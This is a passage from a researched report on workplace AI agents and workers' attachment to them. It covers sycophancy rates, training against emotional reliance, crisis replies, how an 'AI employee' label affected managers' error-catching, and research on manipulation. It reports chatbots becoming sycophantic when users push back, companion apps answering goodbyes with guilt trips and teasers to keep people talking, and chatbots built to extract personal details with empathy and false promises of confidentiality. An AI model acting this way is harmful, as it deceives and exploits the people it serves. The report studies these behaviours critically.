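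This is compatible with the results on warmth training. Friendly wording seems fairly harmless when the content of the answers stays the same, but training a model to sound friendly tends to change the content too. An employer who adjusts an agent's tone should therefore recheck its answers, including those to people who are upset and mistaken.

### Arguing with the agent

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. About 26% concerned careers and professional life, just behind health, the largest category at 27%.

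An automatic grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of these conversations and 25% of those about relationships. People also pushed back on Claude more often when discussing relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

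So the agent may abandon its bounded reply when Ruth writes back. If she answers, "You don't know Tom, he does this to everyone," that pressure makes a model more likely to tell her what she wants to hear. Anthropic does not give a separate figure for quarrels between colleagues. It sorted each conversation by its main topic, so Ruth's could have counted as career or relationships.

Anthropic then tried targeted training with artificial conversations about relationships. These included the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy, such as criticism of Claude's first answer or a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's principles for how Claude should behave.

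Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the opening parts of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, and having them continue as though the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. It also improved on other topics, which is encouraging because no vendor can write training examples for every kind of office dispute. But much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

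### OpenAI's training against emotional reliance

An agent could refuse to take sides about Tom and still encourage Ruth to prefer it to her colleagues. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 partly to discourage such preferences. It wrote guides to good and bad replies, checked them with mental health experts, and trained the model to follow them. It also added a test for emotional reliance, its term for exclusive and harmful attachment to the model, to the standard safety tests for its future models. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

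The company reported that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% across its mental-health categories, including 80% for emotional reliance. It measured the change for emotional reliance in three ways.

| How OpenAI measured it | Earlier model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Automatic grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from about 51% to 98% |
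| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies in hard conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

OpenAI built the automatic test around cases that its models were not yet handling well (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so it exaggerates how badly the older model usually behaved. The clinicians' figure is the smallest. It is probably also the most informative, because people with clinical training judged the replies. But they were comparing GPT-5 with a different older model, and across the mental-health categories they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. All three measures count replies, so they don't show whether any user became less dependent.

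OpenAI also published a sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI over people. In it, the model says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." That sentence would suit Ruth quite well. But the model also says it is glad the user enjoys the conversation, offers to be there at any time, and ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier. A procurement agent should leave those parts out, since they invite another long personal conversation.

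Later tests simulate whole conversations, with a program playing a difficult user, and measure the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports emotional reliance scores of 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 96.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, a drop that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports 96.1% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considers comparable to its predecessor's 98.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the October 2025 ones because the tests differ.

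The 96.1% score applies to single messages. If failures occurred at random, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. In practice, the failures probably cluster in a few conversations, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult scenarios.

Employers should also check which model the scores describe. When OpenAI published the August results, ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were still running the July versions of GPT-5.6, so the new scores did not cover the products people were using for agent work.

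These tests check only whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy, a broader problem that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised in *GPT 5.5* about an earlier model. The cold reply to Ruth would probably pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. It reports better results on emotional reliance for users under 18, which is little help to an employer.

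### When distance hurts

The strongest evidence that coldness can hurt comes from people who already had an AI companion. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year, knowing all along that it was software. After an update made its replies cooler and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it altogether.

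*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who complained to a companion: "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you." *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study of Replika by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues in which users reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

These people had lost a warmth that the product once gave them, so their experience is a good argument against suddenly making an affectionate agent cold. It is a weaker argument against an agent that has been plain from the start. Their experience is also a reason to get the tone right before launch, because correcting it later may hurt the workers who have grown most attached.

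Redirecting a worker to someone else can also feel like rejection. Ruth has just said that nobody in the office understands her, so she might feel dismissed again if the agent sends her straight to her manager, especially if that manager were Tom. Asking whom she would like to talk to avoids sending her to the wrong person, and offering to help with the supplier case makes it clearer that the agent isn't just getting rid of her.

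Some people have nobody suitable to turn to. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. About 22% of people in its sample mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though many others may have done so without mentioning it. An employer can help in a way that a chatbot company usually can't, by paying for confidential counselling and putting the number in the agent's instructions.

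### Reminders that the agent is software

Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argue that these reminders may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case.

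Researchers point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human, and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and, they believe, won't judge them or turn the workplace against them. Confiding then makes them feel closer to it, so reminding them that it isn't human could strengthen the attachment the reminder was meant to weaken. It could also remind someone isolated that their one source of support isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear that the reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, if someone wants to leave this reality to join the chatbot.

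This argument rests on earlier research, and the paper includes no experiment on reminders. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 801 participants supports part of it. They told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the source less when told it was an AI, but its agreement influenced their judgement just as much.

In the bounded reply, the agent mentions that it is software because Ruth has just credited it with understanding her, and because this explains why it can't judge Tom. Repeating the reminder after every personal remark would add nothing and could feel like a rebuke. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think such reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and call for research on when to send or pause them.

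A reminder about who can read the chat may be more useful to a worker. Ruth may believe that the agent can't turn the office against her, but her employer may store everything she types. She should learn this before she confides in the agent, ideally when she first uses it. A warning that appears only after she has described a panic attack comes too late to protect her and may frighten her.

### When it is more than venting

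Ruth's message is ordinary venting, and a short acknowledgement with an offer of help is enough. Suppose that a few weeks later, after a run of late nights, she types, "I can't do this any more." She might mean the supplier contract, or she might mean her life. The agent should ask, because the question costs little if she only meant the contract. If she has written that she wants to die, the reply needs to be quite different:

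> I'm taking what you've written seriously. Are you in danger right now? If you might act on this, call emergency services, or call or text 988 if you're in the US. Is there someone who can stay with you while you call or text? The order can wait.

This reply puts immediate help from people first and sets the work aside. It also reverses the advice to keep personal conversations short, because the agent should not end the conversation or steer it back to an invoice while she may be in danger. OpenAI's sample reply to a frightened user with delusions similarly corrects the false belief gently, suggests ways to calm down, recommends a professional or trusted person, and encourages the user to keep talking.

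The hardest cases have no single alarming message. OpenAI describes signals that are subtle, spread across messages, or hidden in ordinary conversation. In 2025 it listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. Progress since then has been uneven. On the simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, down from its predecessor's 96.7%, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra then made significant gains on conversations with ambiguous signs of risk. An employer should retest crisis replies whenever the model changes.

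OpenAI tested Astra partly with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Such a safeguard conflicts with having an agent remember work facts but forget personal disclosures, because forgetting Ruth's bad weeks would also remove the context that makes her latest message alarming. A separate, short-lived safety record might be a reasonable compromise, but only if workers know about it and managers cannot browse it.

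Employers may also want the agent to alert someone when a worker seems at risk of suicide, but most of those alerts could be false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate held in a company of 10,000 people who all used the agent, about 15 would show such signs in a given week. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 14 people correctly and 100 by mistake.

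A mistaken flag does little harm if it only prompts the agent to ask a careful question and offer a phone number. If it instead sent a message to the worker's manager, about 100 people a week would have their private remarks exposed for no reason, and their colleagues would soon learn to hide their distress from the agent. It would be better to alert a trained person outside the line of management, and the agent should normally ask the worker first. The employer also needs an emergency procedure, agreed with clinicians and explained to staff in advance, for anyone in immediate danger who can't or won't call for help.

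## Do workers check a human-like agent less carefully?

Ruth might be less careful when checking the procurement agent's draft orders if she thinks of the agent as a colleague. The best test of this so far is an experiment with managers. For most of them, it made little difference whether the researchers called the software a tool or an employee. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on the organisational chart caught fewer errors when reviewing the work of an "AI employee".

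The experiment varied a label and did not measure attachment, so it can't show whether people check an agent less carefully because they like it.

### What misplaced trust costs

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 documents and gets 100 of them wrong. If reviewers check every document and spot every error, no wrong documents get through. If they check a random half, about 50 get through, and if they check none, all 100 do.

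A document is worth checking if the check costs less than the damage it prevents on average. Suppose an agent gets 10% of 1,000 documents wrong, a check takes $4 of someone's time, and each wrong document that slips through costs $100. Each unchecked document then costs 0.10 × $100 = $10 on average, so it pays to check them all. A reviewer who believes the agent is wrong only 1% of the time will estimate this cost at $1 and stop checking. Because she trusts the agent too much, her employer saves $4,000 on checks but loses $10,000 to errors. Too little trust also wastes money. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, checking everything would cost $4,000 and prevent $1,000 of damage.

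Real reviewers also miss errors. In the experiment with managers, those who thought they were reviewing a tool's work caught about 41% of the errors. At that rate, checking all 1,000 documents would still miss 59 wrong ones and would barely pay for itself.

People may also skip checks for reasons unrelated to how reliable they think the agent is. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models when workers check what they have delegated, cites research in which people checked less under mental load, complexity and time pressure, often where errors were most likely. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a study of service workers who left AI-generated content unchecked, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. They might not have checked even if they had known the exact error rate.

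### The same documents from a tool, an "AI employee" or a person

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

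Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers all got the same job descriptions, and finance managers all got the same budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted the documents. In the first, the manager had drafted them with an AI tool. In the second, they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisational chart. In the third, they came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

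The researchers scored accuracy with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of her flags that were right. For example, if the documents contain 20 errors and she flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly, she has caught 40% of the errors and 67% of her flags are right. F1 is twice the product of these two shares divided by their sum, which here is 0.5. A manager can't get a high score by flagging everything, because most of her flags would be wrong.

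Managers could also ask for another person to review the documents. Nearly everyone did when nothing was at stake, so the researchers asked again using reward tickets. A manager who asked for a second reviewer now gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if she had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

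The table compares the "AI tool" and "AI employee" labels. Each figure after an arrow is the average for the "AI tool" label plus the researchers' estimate of the effect of the "AI employee" label.

| Measure | All managers (tool → employee) | Managers with AI agents on the chart (tool → employee) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 46% → 48% | 50% → 72% |
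| Responsibility they took themselves | 59% → 58% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI system | 14% → 17% | 19% → 27% |

Among all managers, none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. Among managers with agents on the chart, accuracy fell by about 7 points, or 16%, and requests for further review rose by 22 points. Calling the author a human employee caused no comparable fall in accuracy, so the word "employee" alone does not seem to make people careless.

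These figures come from a draft of March 2026 that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. They published a version with a slightly different title in July. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, it still has the 16% fall among managers with agents on the chart and little change for most others. (The draft dates the experiment to January 2025, but AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026) shows that the researchers registered it in January 2026, so the year in the draft is probably a slip.)

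### How solid is the result?

The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign people to companies. Companies with agents on the chart were larger and more often in technology or finance, and the managers who responded from them tended to be more junior. Something about these companies other than the chart could explain why the label mattered there. Wiles and colleagues found that none of daily AI use, the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern. This makes those three explanations less likely, but the companies may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

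The group is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such companies, it had roughly 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The difference between these managers and the rest was significant at the 5% level for accuracy, the 1% level for requests for review, and only the 10% level for responsibility. The claim that people repeat most readily, that managers shift blame onto the AI, therefore has the weakest support of the three.

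Besides the label, the stories differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. This could explain why they checked the tool more closely, since it's sensible to check new software more closely than software that has worked for half a year. The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and accuracy didn't fall similarly in that group, which counts against this explanation but doesn't eliminate it. About a quarter of the managers in the tool group later failed to identify who had drafted the documents, which could have hidden some of the label's effect.

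The extra requests for review seem less worrying than the fall in accuracy. Even when they thought a tool had written the documents, managers with agents on the chart caught only about 37% of the errors on average, so asking for help was probably the right choice for most of them. The "AI employee" label made their decisions about whether to ask match their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. In a real company, though, a second reviewer's time costs money, and that reviewer may be no more careful than the first.

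In the survey, managers with agents on the chart were more likely than others to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%), but they were the ones whose accuracy fell in the experiment. This should worry any employer that relies on asking staff how carefully they work.

### "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

Wiles explains the missed errors in terms of responsibility. She told HCAMag that managers don't necessarily think the work is so good, but rather that "it's already not my job." Overtrust, the more obvious explanation, doesn't fit very well. The "AI employee" label did not make managers significantly more confident about signing off the documents, and people who think work is excellent don't usually ask someone else to check it.

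She compares the agent to a spreadsheet. Managers who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if everyone at the office calls the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to feel that Steve made the mistake. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, quotes a manager whose colleagues ask about their company's agent, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The company can't hold Kevin accountable, because it can't discipline software or withhold its bonus. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for cases where people assign responsibility to something that cannot bear it.

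Managers tend to assume that they are responsible for mistakes on their team when the subordinate is human. In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles speculates that with an AI employee, they can blame the technical team or the executives who wanted AI employees. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible when AI systems fail.

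This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The label changed both accuracy and the division of responsibility, and the researchers did not separately vary who would answer for mistakes. Managers could also have noticed that they had reviewed poorly and then assigned themselves less responsibility.

If Wiles is right, teaching staff how often an agent makes mistakes will only partly solve the problem, because a manager can know that one document in ten is wrong and still think that finding it is somebody else's job.

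### What the coverage left out

Several accounts of the study report the result for managers with agents on the chart as though it applied to everyone. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, writes that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee, but doesn't mention that the average effect was close to zero. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives the same figure and also leaves out the average. Journalists aren't solely responsible for the omission, since the BCG piece summarises a Harvard Business Review article co-written by three of the study's four authors.

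The 18% is probably the relative drop in the share of errors caught by managers with agents on the chart. In the March draft, that share fell by about 7 points from 37%. Among all managers, it fell by 0.3 points from 41%. The Star, Krass and HCAMag all make clear that the label mattered little for most managers.

*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that participants assigned an AI employee were 7% more worried about being replaced and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use AI. The March draft contradicts this. About 21% of managers in the tool group worried about their job security, and the "AI employee" label changed that share by less than a percentage point.

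The figures on fear and distrust seem to come from the survey before the experiment. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee tended to worry more about their jobs and trust their company's use of AI less. They also tended to be more optimistic about AI, which the coverage mentions less often. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) adds that managers were 13% more likely to feel unsure of their professional identity when leaders framed AI as people. In the draft, this link is also a survey correlation, but Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, at BCG's research institute, describe the loss of identity and trust as a finding of the randomised experiment.

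Correlations like these may have little to do with the label. Rogelberg mentions Lattice, a software company that announced AI "employees" in 2024 and partly backed down after protests. Lattice had also laid off 15% of its human staff. People at a company like that have good reason to worry about their jobs whatever their leaders call the software.

In the experiment, presenting AI as a colleague had no significant effect on managers' interest in adopting AI tools, although some leaders hope it will make staff readier to use them. About 90% of the managers were already interested, so there was little room for an increase. The label did raise the share who were comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee by 11 percentage points, from 58%. Only about a third were comfortable with putting an agent on the organisational chart.

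### Seeming human and seeming safe

The label was a weak form of human-likeness because the managers never talked with ALEX-3. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied something closer to a conversation with a colleague. In an online experiment with 1,256 people, they varied how human-like a system that helps with financial decisions was, to learn how risky people thought it would be to follow its advice.

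They separated cognitive trust, a judgement that an adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which comes from warmth and a feeling that the adviser cares. Affective trust is therefore much closer to attachment than anything in the experiment on managers. People who saw the system as more human had more of both kinds of trust, and both led them to see less risk in its advice.

The effect depended on how much people knew about finance. Among those who knew little, seeing the system as human was associated with more cognitive trust and, through that trust, less perceived risk. People who knew a lot perceived more risk when they saw the system as human, perhaps because a chatty manner strikes experienced investors as unprofessional. If something similar happens in an office, a new accounts clerk would be more likely than the finance director to trust a friendly invoice agent,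 and the clerk is also less able to spot its mistakes.

But, as in the Replika trial, the researchers couldn't assign how human each person found the system, and people who are inclined to trust software may also be inclined to see it as human. Perceived risk also differs from checking, since someone can feel safe and still read every line because her boss requires it. Seeing less risk is a mistake only if the advice is riskier than it seems. In the trust game that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran, human-like design made no difference to how much people staked, which is another reason for caution.

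Earlier findings are mixed. Reani and colleagues describe an experiment, from before chatbots, that gave gambling machines human eyes. People who felt powerless saw more risk in these machines, and people who felt powerful saw less. In a banking study they also cite, perceived risk did not simply rise or fall as the agent's appearance became more human. Employers shouldn't assume that each added human-like feature makes staff a little less careful.

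### When people like the agent

Liking an agent could weaken oversight even if a worker checks every document. Oversight also requires her to report the errors she finds and, if there are too many, accept that the agent must be withdrawn. She might quietly correct its mistakes instead, as people sometimes do for a colleague they like.

Neither the experiment on managers nor the one on financial advice measured whether people check a human-like agent less carefully. Carpenter's interviews with bomb-disposal operators are closer to the question, but they can't show whether the operators' fondness for particular robots affected their decisions. The users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o were mostly defending a product they had chosen and were not responsible for checking.

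In the experiment on managers, 92% were willing to coach the writer when they thought a human had written the drafts, compared with 84% when they thought a tool had. The "AI employee" label raised willingness by only about 3 points, which could be chance. So calling software an employee did not clearly make managers more willing to help it improve, at least when they had never used it.

Unreported corrections would do more damage than they seem to. Suppose the agent gets 100 documents in 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch 41 of them. If they correct all 41 but report only half, the log will show about 20 errors, and the agent will appear to be wrong 2% of the time. If a check costs $4 and an error costs $100, a manager who relies on the log will conclude that each unchecked document costs $2 on average and that checking isn't worth it, when the true average is $10.

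An error log may be short because reporting is slow rather than because staff are fond of the agent. A worker can correct a total in ten seconds, but filling in a form takes five minutes. An employer should make reporting easier before it tries to address attachment, for example by having the software record each correction automatically. That would also remove most of the awkwardness for workers who feel disloyal about complaining. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so the version that staff like best could be the one that most needs checking.

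### A named owner

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for anything it does wrong. Her experiment didn't test this, but it follows from her explanation, since managers can't leave an error to Kevin if the company has told them they are responsible for his errors.

In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that it helps to treat agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. This conflicts with the study less than the titles suggest. Fuller also wants people to stay responsible for oversight, and these practices all work without giving the agent a human name or a place on the organisational chart. Kropp, who co-wrote the study, told Rogelberg that the researchers aren't telling companies to keep AI off the chart, only to manage the change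 in behaviour that it causes.

Naming an owner for an agent could lead other workers to leave its errors to that person. If Ruth approves the procurement agent's orders and sees a notice on her screen that Priya owns the agent, Ruth may decide that errors are Priya's responsibility. It would be better to divide the responsibility explicitly. Priya would answer for the agent's settings and permissions, and for stopping it when it goes wrong, while Ruth would answer for each order she approves.

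An agent's owner also needs time to check its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that it is crucial to know how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The experiment allowed about four minutes a document, or 120 documents in an eight-hour day without a break. If each agent drafts 60 documents a day, one person can review the work of only two agents, and at that pace she may still miss more than half of the errors. A manager named as the owner of 30 such agents would be held responsible for their work without being able to oversee it.

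An owner who gets blamed for every error has a reason to keep errors out of the log. She should have to answer for ignoring a problem or failing to fix it, not for reporting one.

### Calling it a tool

Labeling an agent as a tool is an easy change, and the experiment supports it for companies that already list agents on their org charts. Managers at those companies scored 0.44 when they thought a tool had written the documents and about 0.37 when they thought ALEX-3 had. The label made no clear difference at other companies, so they would lose little by calling the agent a tool too.

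The managers' own part in the drafting may matter more than the word "tool", though. The managers in that group also read that they themselves had used the tool to draft the documents, which made the drafts partly theirs. A screen that reads "You are approving an order that you prepared with the procurement agent" is closer to what the experiment tested than one that only replaces "Kevin" with "procurement agent". But the wording has to be true. If the agent drafted the order overnight without anyone asking, the screen should show that and name the person who has to check it.

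The experiment doesn't show what happens when a company takes an agent off the org chart after a year. Staff may keep calling it by a human name, such as Kevin, so it's easier to leave a new agent off the chart from the start.

### Showing where it might be wrong

Reviewers who can't check everything catch more errors if they know which documents are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent processes 1,000 documents and gets 100 wrong. It marks half of the documents as uncertain, because a scan was blurred or two prices disagreed, and 80 of the wrong ones are in that half. Reviewers who check only the marked half, and catch every error in it, will miss 20 wrong documents. If they checked a random half instead, they would miss about 50.

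The marks help only if they show which documents are more likely to need checking. Random marks are clutter, and if an agent marks nearly every document, people learn to ignore the marks. Even when the marks are informative, reviewers may assume that unmarked documents are safe and stop reading them. An employer should therefore keep checking a random sample of unmarked documents, which would also show whether the marks are still reliable.

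Each mark should also come with a reason, such as a blurred scan. A general warning like "AI can make mistakes" appears on every document, so it can't help a reviewer decide which ones to check.

### A second reviewer is not a substitute

Wiles and colleagues advise companies to set minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions and to design escalation so that it adds to careful checking instead of replacing it. For example, a reviewer who catches 41% of errors leaves 59 out of 100. If she then passes the documents to a second reviewer who independently catches 41% of the rest, about 35 remain. But if the first reviewer skims because she knows someone else will look, and catches 10%, about 53 remain after both reviews, only about six fewer than one careful reviewer would leave alone. Both two-reviewer totals are probably too low, since two people tend to miss the same subtle mistakes.

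A workable rule is that workers must record what they checked and what they are unsure about before they escalate a document. For a purchase order, they might have to compare the supplier, price and cancellation terms with the original quote. If the price looks odd and they can't tell why, they should note that when they escalate the order, so the second reviewer knows where to start.

The rule shouldn't make asking for help unpleasant, because many of the managers who asked for a second reviewer had missed most of the errors and needed one. It also shouldn't require a full checklist for everything. For a $20 order of printer paper, the check would cost more than the order, and people would soon learn to tick boxes without reading. People also need to follow the rule on busy afternoons, when they are most tempted to skip it. If the service workers in the Axios report are typical, whether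 they do depends largely on whether anyone looks at the results.

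## Can a worker's attachment be used to manipulate them?

Checking orders protects Ruth from the procurement agent's mistakes, but it protects her less from someone who uses her fondness for the agent to get something out of her, such as a secret or an approval. Experiments show that a chatbot can keep people talking after they have said goodbye, and that a sympathetic one can draw out personal information without alarming them. But the people in those experiments had only just started using the chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured whether workers attached to an agent are easier to influence than their colleagues, so that link is an inference.

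### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, whereas persuasion by reasons gives them something to judge. If the agent tells Ruth that Hartley's quote expires at midnight, she can check the date and decide whether it matters. If it tells her that it will be hurt if she ignores its advice, she learns nothing about Hartley, and the remark can sway her only if she cares about the agent.

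Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one influential view, that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits deception well, but not guilt trips or nagging, which people usually notice and still call manipulative. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers all of these, because it includes both deceiving people and playing on a supposed weakness. Ruth's attachment could be such a weakness. Appeals to emotion aren't always manipulative, though. A photograph of a solvent burn may frighten a laboratory buyer into ordering better gloves, but this isn't manipulative because the fear fits the danger.

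A vendor could exploit a worker's bond with an agent to increase use or sales, and an employer could exploit it to get information or compliance. An outsider could impersonate the agent or take control of it. The agent could also manipulate people through behavior it learned in training that no one planned.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

The best evidence on vendors comes from companion chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a human user on six popular apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation to 37.4% of goodbyes overall, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

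The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and say goodbye. The companion answered each goodbye with one of six randomly assigned replies, five of them taken from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
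| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people each read one of the replies and imagined using the app. The plain goodbye in that experiment had slightly different wording.

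De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased messages by up to 14 times. The baseline was close to zero, since at least three quarters of the people who got a plain goodbye sent no further message. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds. Some of the increase over a plain goodbye is surely ordinary manners, because anyone who hears that there is "one more thing" will ask what it is.

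The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, and anger led some to write back and object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. The guilt result is weak evidence about attachment, because a person is more likely to feel guilty about leaving someone close. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect in a single short chat, and they leave open whether it would have more effect on users who have formed a bond. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but neither is long enough for much of a relationship to form.

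Unlike the hint, the clingy replies made people want to stop using the app. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the clingy replies and keep the hint.

### What changes when the employer pays

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and in-app purchases, so longer conversations can increase their revenue. When an employer pays a fixed price per user, the vendor earns nothing extra from longer conversations and has to pay for the additional computing. Its incentive to prolong them is therefore much weaker, unless it charges by the message or its contract renewal depends on usage. De Freitas and colleagues excluded general-purpose assistants from their study, so their 37.4% figure doesn't show how often workplace agents manipulate users.

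A workplace agent also has good reasons to speak up when someone is leaving. If Hartley's quote expires at midnight, Ruth would want to know before she goes home. The agent should tell her that outright, because a line like "Before you go, there's something about Hartley you'll want to see" makes her stay to find out whether it matters.

A vendor that charges per seat has more to gain from workers' attachment when a contract is up for renewal. An agent that told staff it would miss them, or asked them to speak up for it, would be using their attachment to make a sale. None of the research here documents a vendor doing this. But users of GPT-4o campaigned to keep it, which suggests how useful such loyalty could be to a vendor.

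### Which chatbots get people to talk?

For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues built chatbots to extract personal details. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of four strategies with one of three language models, and told participants the study's full purpose only afterwards. One strategy was to chat normally, without seeking personal details. A "direct" chatbot openly asked for them in every reply, and a "user-benefits" chatbot answered the person's question before asking. A "reciprocal" chatbot also showed empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured the person of confidentiality.

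The best strategy depends on what the chatbot's owner wants. The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most details, with no clear difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected fewer, but still significantly more than the ordinary one. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and saw less privacy risk in it than in the direct and user-benefits chatbots.

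People also told the reciprocal chatbot the truth more often. The researchers checked some answers against details participants had already given the recruitment company, and confirmed that 40 people had given false answers. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefits chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to an ordinary one. Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, which seems fair if the chatbot's owner wants true answers without raising suspicion. One person said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another said talking to a reciprocal one was like chatting with a friend.

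Empathy may not explain the whole effect, because the reciprocal chatbot's questions also followed more naturally from what people had said. A few people found its stories inauthentic. Everyone had only one session, so the experiment shows how a friendly manner affects strangers but doesn't test the effect of an established bond.

Ruth's employer already knows her name, age and job, which were among the details people in the experiment commonly gave away. But it may not know that she is looking for another job or trying to get pregnant. A false name, which some participants used to protect themselves, would not protect Ruth on a company account.

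The assurance of confidentiality is the most troubling part of the technique when an employer's agent uses it. If the agent tells Ruth that her remarks will stay between them, but her employer stores the chat, the agent has deceived her. This could happen without any plan to extract secrets, if a designer wants the agent to sound reassuring and nobody checks what it promises.

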